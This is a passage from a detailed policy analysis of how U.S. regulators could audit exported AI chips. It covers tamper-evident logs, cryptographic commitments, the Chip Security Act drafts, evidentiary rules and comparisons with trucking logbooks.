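The explained cases also need checking, because a thief could write a false repair ticket. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing center, where about 0.45 percent needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, the 4,096 chips would need about 18 replacements a year. This site's 12 returns and nine open tickets total 21, which is unremarkable if it has been running for about a year, but 60 would need an explanation. The comparison is rough because the rate comes from about five replacements a year at one site, and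 because some tickets may be for chips that need only a minor repair.

A ticket should also expire. If the data center reports that it sent a chip for repair in March, the repair shop's signature should appear within a few weeks. If it doesn't, the chip joins the five that need investigating.

The auditor could first check where the five chips were installed. If they were all in one server, a fault there might explain why they aren't reporting, although the auditor would still have to account for the other three chips. If they came from five servers, someone may have removed them individually. At $40,000 to $60,000 each, the five are worth $200,000 to $300,000, which is enough to justify a few phone calls and possibly a visit.

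BIS could also ask to see the chips. Avellar proposes choosing serial numbers at random from a registry and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. The short deadline makes it difficult to bring a chip back from another country. She would use these requests as routine checks, with replacement chips on loan to limit disruption. They would work at least as well for a few chips that had stopped responding. Embassy staff would need secure storage and training to spot a replica or a switched serial number.

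Rebuilding.tech points out that a chip going offline is itself a reason to investigate. Reconciling the licensing records with the chip logs makes this practical by narrowing the chips to investigate from 4,084 to five. IAPS also expected location checks to work better when combined with a central registry.

### What a log can't repair

A Merkle tree protects false entries from alteration just as it protects true ones. If an exporter records 800 chips as "adapters", the log will prove years later only that the entry hasn't changed. The best defense is to get the first entry from a machine or from someone with no reason to lie, for example by having the server maker challenge every chip before shipping.

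Chips that never enter the log are a more serious problem. Avellar writes that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on routine facility inspections contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began considering a much broader range of information about each country. A chip log could create similar false confidence if every declared chip responds on time.

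The remedy is to start the audit trail at manufacture, so that every chip has a first entry and someone has to account for it from then on. *Ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* notes that most makers of AI chips already issue serial numbers. It also argues for registering too many chips at first, because removing a chip later is much easier than tracking one down to add it.

Huizenga's amendment would leave an important gap in the audit trail, because its requirements wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States. In several prosecuted cases, straw buyers allegedly claimed that their customers were American. A log that began at export would miss chips bought this way, because the smugglers wouldn't declare the export honestly. The chip designer could still voluntarily record manufacture and first sale, and investigators could compare those entries with any chip they later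 found in China.

The company running the log can also cheat. It could show BIS a version in which eight chips are still in Singapore, and show a buyer another version in which the Singapore company has sold them. Each version would have its own valid checkpoints and proofs, so BIS and the buyer would notice only if they compared checkpoints, and they may never speak to each other.

Independent witnesses can prevent this. Before a witness signs a new checkpoint, it requires a proof that the checkpoint is consistent with the last one it signed. Readers accept a checkpoint only if at least *t* of the *n* witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting checkpoints would need at least 2*t* signatures in total, so at least 2*t* − *n* witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses, the log operator has to corrupt at least one if readers require three signatures, and at least three if readers require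 four.

Requiring more signatures also makes breakdowns more likely. If four of five witnesses must sign, two offline witnesses are enough to stop new checkpoints. The witnesses should have different interests, for example BIS, Singapore's trade ministry, a chip designer, an insurer and a university. They would see only hashes, so none would need to learn anything about the chips or their owners.

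### Proving totals without naming customers

Companies will be reluctant to put their records in a shared log. The full record would show competitors who bought how many chips and where, and would show thieves which buildings hold them. Export declarations are confidential for similar reasons.

The log can store hashes while the companies keep the records. A company should combine each field with a long random number before hashing it. Otherwise, because serial numbers follow patterns, a rival could hash every likely number until one matched. To reveal a field, the company gives the auditor the field and its random number, and the auditor hashes them together and checks the result against the log. The Texas company could show a bank the license number and quantity for a shipment while keeping the price and the buyer's name secret.

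This also lets a company delete personal data, since destroying the record and its random number leaves only a hash that doesn't reveal what the record contained. A company could abuse this to destroy evidence. The hash would at least prove that a record had existed, and the company would have to explain why the record was missing if the EAR's retention period hadn't ended.

Totals need a different tool. The cloud provider with linked sites in Tokyo and Osaka had restricted customers with an aggregate TPP of 12,309,600, just over the limit. Suppose it takes nine B200s from the robotics company, which lowers the total to 11,985,600. It wants to prove this to an auditor without disclosing how much each customer rents. It can publish a commitment for each customer:

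C = gᵛ × hʳ

Here *v* is the customer's TPP, *r* is a secret random number, and *g* and *h* are public values chosen so that nobody knows how one relates to the other. The arithmetic uses a number system in which working backwards from C is impractical. The random number hides *v*, and the provider can't later claim a different *v* for the same commitment.

Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so multiplying the three restricted customers' commitments gives a commitment to their combined TPP. The provider reveals only the total, 11,985,600, and the sum of the three random numbers. The auditor computes a commitment from these two numbers and checks that it matches the product. To keep the total secret too, the provider can use a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between two limits.

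The provider also needs a range proof for each customer, showing that the customer's TPP is not negative. Otherwise the provider could invent a customer with a TPP of minus 5,000,000 to bring its total under the limit. Some cryptocurrencies have used such proofs for years to hide payment amounts.

A correct sum can still leave out a customer. To prevent this, the provider should commit to the computing power of all its customers and of its idle chips, and prove that everything adds up to the capacity of the sites. If the chips in the earlier example are all it has, the sum looks like this:

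| Group | TPP |
|---|---|
| Restricted customers | 11,985,600 |
| Other and exempt customers | 13,532,800 |
| Idle chips | 324,000 |
| All chips at both sites | 25,842,400 |

The auditor can calculate the last line from the chips in the log, so if the provider omits a customer, the other lines won't add up to it. The provider can still put a customer in the wrong group. The second group includes the Hangzhou retailer, whose 200 B200s have a combined TPP of 7,200,000 and are left out of the restricted total only because the retailer uses them for product recommendations. If that were false, the restricted total would be 19,185,600. A commitment can't prove which group a customer belongs in, so the auditor has to read some customer files in confidence, starting with those of the exempt customers.

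A provider with five large customers would find it simpler to show a trusted auditor the whole list. The cryptography is more useful when several competitors have to combine their figures. Avellar suggests that cloud companies share information about customers that spread their work across several providers, much as banks share information to detect fraud. With cryptographic commitments, the companies could add up a customer's rentals without telling one another how much each had sold.

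If a Shenzhen company rents 700 H100s from each of three providers, each provider's commitment hides a TPP of 11,082,400, for a total of 33,247,200. To add these figures, the providers would first have to agree on a common label for the customer, perhaps one that a neutral party computes from its company registration number. If the customer rented through three different front companies, it would get three labels, and the providers wouldn't know to combine its totals. Even a correct sum wouldn't prove a violation, because the threshold applies to a single data center or a linked group. But BIS would know which customer to ask about.

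## Standards that would make the trail acceptable to a regulator

BIS has no rule for deciding whether to accept a cloud provider's mathematical proof that its restricted customers are below the computing threshold, even if the proof is sound. It also has no standards for the keys and clocks behind chip logs, or for what an official may conclude when a chip doesn't reply. Congress may soon require BIS to write some of these standards. For the rest, BIS could borrow from security standards, court rules and other industries that rely on machine records.

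### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to include a way to check for diversion to China or another country under a US arms embargo. As of December 9, 2026, it had not yet become law. The day before, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had released the negotiated text of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version includes the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote that week.

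The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. By July, senators planned to add all three chip bills to their own defense bill through a manager's amendment, a package of changes that the bill's leaders support, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). The defense bill was stalled because Democrats had voted against opening debate. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott first signaled his support on December 3. His approval allowed negotiators to include the three bills.

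The negotiated bill has more than 4,000 pages and may word the chip provisions differently from earlier versions, so companies should check the final text. The amendment that Huizenga offered to the House defense bill in June 2026 is a detailed guide to what the Act might require. It would accept four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips
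- periodic attestations by a company with its headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary or another company that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for
- "ping-based" location checks, in which a trusted landmark server times the chip's replies
- any other method, or combination of methods, that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern

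In this list, "attestation" means a statement by a company, not a signed measurement from a chip. Earlier drafts called it a "certification". An American cloud company could use an attestation for its servers in Singapore if Commerce found that the company kept secure control of them throughout their use, repair and disposal. The Singapore company from the earlier examples would need an audit or a location check, unless Commerce decided it was reliable. A joint audit trail could qualify under the fourth option.

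Commerce could require different methods for different regions and companies. The amendment doesn't direct it to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, and the first requirements must use techniques that are already feasible when the Act becomes law. Chips not meant for data centers would be exempt, as would factories unless they also designed the chips.

The requirement is also narrower than the EAR. If the Singapore company moved its servers to Malaysia without the necessary license, it would violate the EAR, but the mechanism would only have to show that the servers were not in a country of concern. Signal delay is well suited to that task. Commerce would also have to study ways of detecting illegal *access* to chips, but the requirement covers only diversion.

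### What companies would have to report, and when

The biggest change between versions is in what companies would have to report:

| Version | Accepted methods | Deadline for the first mechanisms | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | Not listed | 180 days | License holders report credible information about a wrong location, wrong user or tampering |
| July and August 2025 drafts | Listed | One year | Same as in May 2025 |
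| March 2026 committee version | Listed | One year | The final rule must require a report when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted |
| June 2026 amendment | Listed | One year | The final rule may include such a requirement |

An early text from the House Select Committee on China defines a chip security mechanism only in general terms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July, added the list and extended the deadline. It also dropped a planned study of ways to check what chips are computing. That study could have helped BIS enforce its later control on remote access.

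*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), a discussion draft, kept the duty to report "credible information", so a company would need some positive sign of trouble, such as a reply from Hong Kong, before it had to report a chip. Under the committee's March 2026 version, a chip's failure to reply could be enough to require a report once the company had had reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. In the earlier example of 100,000 exported chips, 1,495 didn't reply for a month, and only 500 of those were in China. Companies would have had to report many of the other 995 unless they found an explanation in time. The June amendment lets Commerce decide whether to require such reports, which would mean less work for BIS but could leave it relying on companies to report problems voluntarily.

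If the president signed the June version on December 20, 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report on possible mechanisms by July 18, 2027, propose rules by September 16 and issue a final rule by December 20. That leaves 95 days between the proposed and final rules. BIS is giving the public about 60 days to comment on its November 2026 rule, so a similar comment period would leave the agency about five weeks to consider the comments.

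In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that the Act's deadlines are much too long. Commerce would have two years to assess possible improvements and two more to require them, so better mechanisms might not be mandatory until about four years after enactment. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. The Super Micro allegations support this objection, since advance notice gives a dishonest buyer time to set up replicas. The June wording would allow surprise visits, so BIS could fix the problem in its final rule without waiting for Congress.

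The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, who recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him in technical discussions that the company could of course implement the measures. Nvidia put nothing in writing for Foster and didn't respond to the magazine, but its later promise to verify the location of foreign neoclouds' chips makes his account easier to believe.

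The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would create work for 10 more full-time employees at BIS, costing $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate covers writing rules, processing licenses, identifying unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. It doesn't list investigating chips that fail their checks, which could easily take more than 10 people.

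### Technical standards BIS could use

The Act would leave BIS to decide what makes a mechanism reliable. It could refer to standards that chip designers and security engineers already know:

| Need | Existing standard | What the standard covers | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity and attestation | SPDM and RFC 9334 | Messages for challenging a device, and the roles of the parties | Usually the maker |
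| Protection of keys | FIPS 140-3 | Design and physical protection of cryptographic modules | Accredited laboratories, then a government program |
| Firmware integrity | NIST SP 800-193 | Protecting firmware, detecting changes and restoring it | Usually the maker |
| Trusted time | RFC 3161 | Signed time stamps | Usually an auditor of the time-stamping service |
| Log integrity | RFC 9162 | Merkle-tree logs and their proofs | Anyone who checks the proofs |

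The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF, sets the format of the messages a verifier uses to request a device's certificates and signed measurements. Nvidia's attestation software for its data center chips already uses it. If BIS required every chipmaker to support SPDM, an auditor could use similar tools for Nvidia and AMD chips. RFC 9334 is less useful as a legal requirement because it describes an architecture and has no test that a product can pass or fail.

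Neither document shows how hard it is to steal a chip's key. FIPS 140-3 comes closer to addressing this. It is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and performs encryption. Level 1 requires very little physical protection. Level 2 requires tampering to leave visible signs, Level 3 requires much stronger resistance to physical attack, and Level 4 adds protection against attacks such as manipulating the voltage. BIS would have reason to ask for Level 3 or higher, because the data center's owner may be the attacker.

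A FIPS 140-3 certificate covers a specific module and version, so a certificate for a software library on a server doesn't cover the AI chip beside it. A laboratory may not have tested a product described as "designed to meet FIPS 140-3". Certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, were due to move to a historical list in September 2026, so they are a poor basis for a new requirement.

It is unclear whether the attestation hardware in any current AI chip has a FIPS 140-3 certificate at a level suited to export control. BIS should treat a chip as uncertified until its maker supplies the number of a certificate that covers the module holding the attestation key, in the hardware and firmware versions the chip uses. Anyone can look up the number in a database run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that issued the standard.

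NIST also publishes SP 800-193, which gives guidelines for protecting firmware, detecting unauthorized changes and recovering from them. NIST doesn't certify products against it, so a chipmaker's claim to comply isn't verified by NIST. BIS could require an independent laboratory to test the claim, as it already does for the performance of some chips bound for China.

A separate standard for time is needed because a chip's clock may be wrong, and its operator may be able to change it. A verifier can establish when the chip signed without relying on that clock. Suppose the verifier sends a new random number at 9:00:00 and receives the signed answer, then an outside service signs a hash of the answer together with the time, 9:00:05. The chip must have signed within those five seconds. RFC 3161 sets the format for such time stamps. Location checks require a more precise measurement of the interval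 between challenge and reply, since an error of a tenth of a millisecond changes the chip's calculated maximum distance from the landmark by 10 kilometers. Rules should therefore also specify how often landmark operators must test their clocks and confirm their servers' positions.

RFC 9162 describes the logs used for website certificates. BIS could adopt its proofs but would have to define what each chip entry contains. The standards leave many choices open, so BIS would also need a profile, a short document that fixes those choices for one purpose. The profile could set the required version of SPDM, the minimum FIPS level, the frequency of challenges and the number of witnesses for each checkpoint. Without one, two companies could both comply with the standards and still produce records that no auditor could compare.

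### From a log entry to evidence

The Singapore company's file should contain the original signed message, the random number, the chip's certificates, proof that nobody had revoked them at the time, and the reference values then in force. An auditor who opens the file in five years will need these records to repeat the check and can't do so from a column of passing results. A spreadsheet made from the message is a useful summary but doesn't preserve the signature.

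The company should keep the raw data unchanged and make its summaries from that. This practice would fit well with Part 762's requirements for copies, which include a record of every change. The company should also keep the software version that produced each summary, because a bug can turn an accurate message into an incorrect table.

If prosecutors want to use the file in a US court, they have to show that it is authentic, meaning that it is what they say it is. They also have to deal with hearsay, an out-of-court statement by a person that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. Three Federal Rules of Evidence are especially relevant:

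- **Rule 803(6)** is the hearsay exception for business records. It covers a record that someone with knowledge made, or supplied the information for, at about the time of the event, if the business regularly made and kept such records. The other side can still have the record excluded by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy.
- **Rule 902(13)** lets a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate results. The party using the record then doesn't need a witness in court to authenticate it.
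- **Rule 902(14)** does the same for copies of electronic data, usually by comparing the hash of the copy with the hash of the original.

The last two rules, which took effect in December 2017, require advance notice so that the other side can inspect and challenge the records. They settle only whether a record is authentic, not whether its contents are true.

Whether a machine's output is hearsay can depend on how much of it a person supplied. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man charged with illegally reentering the United States argued that agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors used a Google Earth image with a marker at the GPS coordinates an agent recorded. The appeals court held that a marker placed automatically by the program was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. A marker that someone had placed and labeled by hand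 would have been hearsay.

The same distinction applies to chip logs. A landmark's automatic record of a 4-millisecond reply is machine output, so any dispute over it would mostly be about whether the equipment worked. The "compute zone" that an operator types into Fleet Intelligence is a person's claim about location. It might qualify as a business record, but a judge could exclude it if the operator had a motive to lie.

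A jury would also need someone, probably an expert witness, to explain why a 4-millisecond reply means the chip can't be in Hainan. The expert's method would have to satisfy Rule 702's reliability test. In criminal cases, the defendant has a constitutional right to confront witnesses, so an analyst who writes a report for the trial will usually have to testify. Certificates can save time with routine records but can't replace expert testimony on disputed conclusions.

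BIS can also seek civil penalties before an administrative law judge, who doesn't have to follow the courts' rules of evidence and can weigh almost any relevant material. BIS still has to show that a violation was more likely than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, including proof that the defendant acted willfully. A log entry could therefore be enough for BIS to open an inquiry and could help in a civil case, but be far too little for a conviction.

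### How truck logs replaced paper

American trucking shows how a regulator can use machine logs as routine evidence. Federal rules limit how long truckers may drive without rest. For decades, drivers recorded their hours on paper, which made it easy to log breaks they never took.

In 2012, Congress ordered a switch to electronic logging devices. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) issued its final rule in December 2015, and most drivers had to comply two years later. The device connects to the truck's engine and automatically records the time, location, distance and engine hours every hour while the truck is moving and whenever certain events occur. Inspectors can read the record at the roadside and order a driver off the road if it shows too many hours.

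Several details of the rule would be useful for chips. Drivers can correct a log, but they have to explain the change, and the device keeps the original entry. They can't simply relabel recorded driving time as rest. When a truck moves without anyone logged in, the trucking company must assign the trip to a driver or explain it, much as a data center would have to explain a chip missing from its log.

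The rule also covers broken devices. A driver must report a malfunction to the company within 24 hours and keep paper records in the meantime, and the company normally has eight days to fix the device. An honest driver can therefore keep working legally, but nobody can use a broken device as a permanent excuse.

The rule needed more than reliable equipment to gain acceptance. A federal appeals court threw out an earlier version in 2011 because the FMCSA hadn't dealt with the risk that trucking companies would use the devices to harass drivers. The agency added protections, and the same court upheld the new rule in 2016. The court rejected a claim that the devices were an unreasonable search, partly because trucking was already heavily regulated. Congress also limited the use of the data to enforcing safety and related rules.

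Manufacturers certify their own devices, however, and the FMCSA has had to remove many from its approved list. Self-certification would be even riskier for AI chips, since each one is worth tens of thousands of dollars to a smuggler. Regulators also hoped the logs would improve safety, but a 2021 study by Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that accidents did not fall after the mandate, although violations of the driving limits did, and that some drivers appeared to speed more to make up for lost hours. Smugglers might similarly respond to chip logs by renting computing power through front companies instead of moving hardware.

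A truck log is also easier to interpret than a chip log. When a truck log shows that the engine ran for 14 hours, an inspector only has to work out who was driving. But an inspector knows almost nothing about where a chip was if it sent no reports for 14 hours.

### Why an alarm isn't enough for a penalty

The uncertainty about silent chips becomes a serious problem when BIS checks a very large number of them. Suppose there are 1,000,000 exported chips, of which 1 percent, or 10,000, have been diverted. A test raises an alarm for 90 percent of the diverted chips and for 2 percent of the others:

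0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000 real alarms

0.02 × 990,000 = 19,800 false alarms

BIS receives 28,800 alarms, of which 9,000, or about 31 percent, are real. The test is accurate for any single chip, but there are 99 chips that were not diverted for every one that was, so a small error rate produces more false alarms than real ones. If only 0.1 percent of the chips had been diverted, about 4 percent of the alarms would be real.

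An alarm from this test is not enough for even a civil penalty, because the flagged chip is more likely to be where it should be. The test would also miss 1,000 diverted chips, so a clean result shouldn't protect a company from inspection.

The alarm is still very useful because BIS would find a diverted chip in about 31 percent of its follow-up checks, compared with 1 percent without it. If BIS ran a second test with the same error rates on the flagged chips, it would flag 8,100 of the 9,000 diverted chips and 396 of the other 19,800. About 95 percent of the chips that failed both tests would be diverted.

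A second test helps rule out a false alarm only if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. If a bad cable caused the first failure, another ping an hour later will probably fail too. A video call, a repair record or a visit is a better second test because it doesn't depend on the cable. When the result could be a large fine, BIS should have someone look for the chip in person.

There would be fewer cases than alarms because each server holds several chips. If all eight chips in a server always raised alarms together, 28,800 alarms would come from 3,600 servers. Each of the 10 employees in the budget office's estimate would still have 360 servers to check on top of their other work, so most of the first checks would have to be automated or done by companies.

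Deadlines would keep these cases from staying open indefinitely. BIS has set none, and the June amendment mentions only a "reasonable time" to check or repair a mechanism. One possible schedule would be:

| Time since the first missed check | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 days | The system opens a case if the chip has missed every daily check |
| 10 days | The operator supplies a repair, storage or shipping record, or restores the connection |
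| 20 days | An independent auditor inspects the chip by video or in person |
| 30 days | The auditor refers an unresolved case to BIS |

A reply that places a chip in a country of concern should go to BIS immediately, since waiting would help a smuggler. But a damaged undersea cable could justify extending the deadline for a whole region.

BIS could then penalize companies for conduct it can prove, such as ignoring three requests, refusing an inspection or leaving a connection broken for months, even if it cannot show that a missing chip is in China. Under the June amendment, a breach of the Act or its regulations would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, so BIS could make these duties enforceable. It could also withhold an operator's next license while a case was open, but this could cost an innocent company as much as a fine, so there should be a quick way to appeal.

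### Who should run the checks

The chip maker, BIS or a certified third party could run the system that sends the challenges and keeps the results. CSET prefers a third party for location checks, mainly to avoid conflicts of interest. Each has something the others lack:

| Operator | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | It knows its chips and already runs the necessary services | It earns money from the customers it would be checking |
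| BIS | It has legal authority and doesn't profit from chip sales | It has few staff, old software and limited reach abroad |
| Certified third party | It can be independent of both the seller and the buyer | It needs access to secrets, a source of income and supervision |

The case for the chip maker is mostly practical. Nvidia has the certificates and reference values, already runs a verification service, and can investigate a firmware fault faster than anyone else. A new organization might take years to reach the same standard, and the Act's first deadline would be only one year away. But a chip maker that reports a large customer to BIS may lose billions of dollars in sales. And if it checks only its own products, BIS would need a separate arrangement with each chip maker.

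BIS wouldn't face that conflict, and a court might find its records easier to follow because fewer parties would handle them. The agency could also check an alarm directly against confidential license files. But banks and governments abroad may object to an American agency regularly contacting machines in their buildings. BIS would also have to run a reliable service around the clock, which would be hard with its current staff and software.

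A third party could serve several chip makers and hire specialists without waiting for a federal budget. International standards for laboratories and inspection bodies, such as ISO/IEC 17025 and 17020, already require competence and impartiality. BIS could also use the January 2026 rule's conditions for testing laboratories as a model.

Independence also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists led by Esther Duflo compared pollution auditors whom factories chose and paid with auditors who were assigned at random and paid from a central fund. Inspectors repeated some of the second group's measurements. The auditors chosen by factories routinely reported that polluting factories met the limits. The randomly assigned auditors were much more truthful, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. BIS could likewise assign auditors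 at random, pay them from a fee on each exported chip, and repeat some of their checks.

Whoever runs the system will learn who owns the chips, where they are and when they stop working. US export law already protects much of the licensing information that companies give BIS, and the June amendment would extend that protection to information under the Act. Federal employees can also face criminal charges for disclosing trade secrets. A private operator's staff might not be covered in the same way, so the operator's contract should limit what data it collects, who can see the data and how long the operator keeps it. The law could also restrict use of the data to export enforcement, as Congress restricted use of truck log data to enforcing safety rules.

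Companies would need a fair way to challenge an operator's mistakes. The June amendment would apply a part of the Export Control Reform Act that largely exempts BIS from the usual court review of agency decisions, so companies couldn't count on judges to correct a badly designed system. They should be able to see the evidence behind an alarm, submit their own records and ask a different auditor to repeat the check.

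These jobs can be split among several organizations. The chip maker could supply the certificates and reference values, a third party could send the challenges and keep the log, and BIS could choose the auditors and decide on penalties. A dishonest chip maker could still issue a false certificate, but it couldn't delete the log entry where that certificate first appeared.
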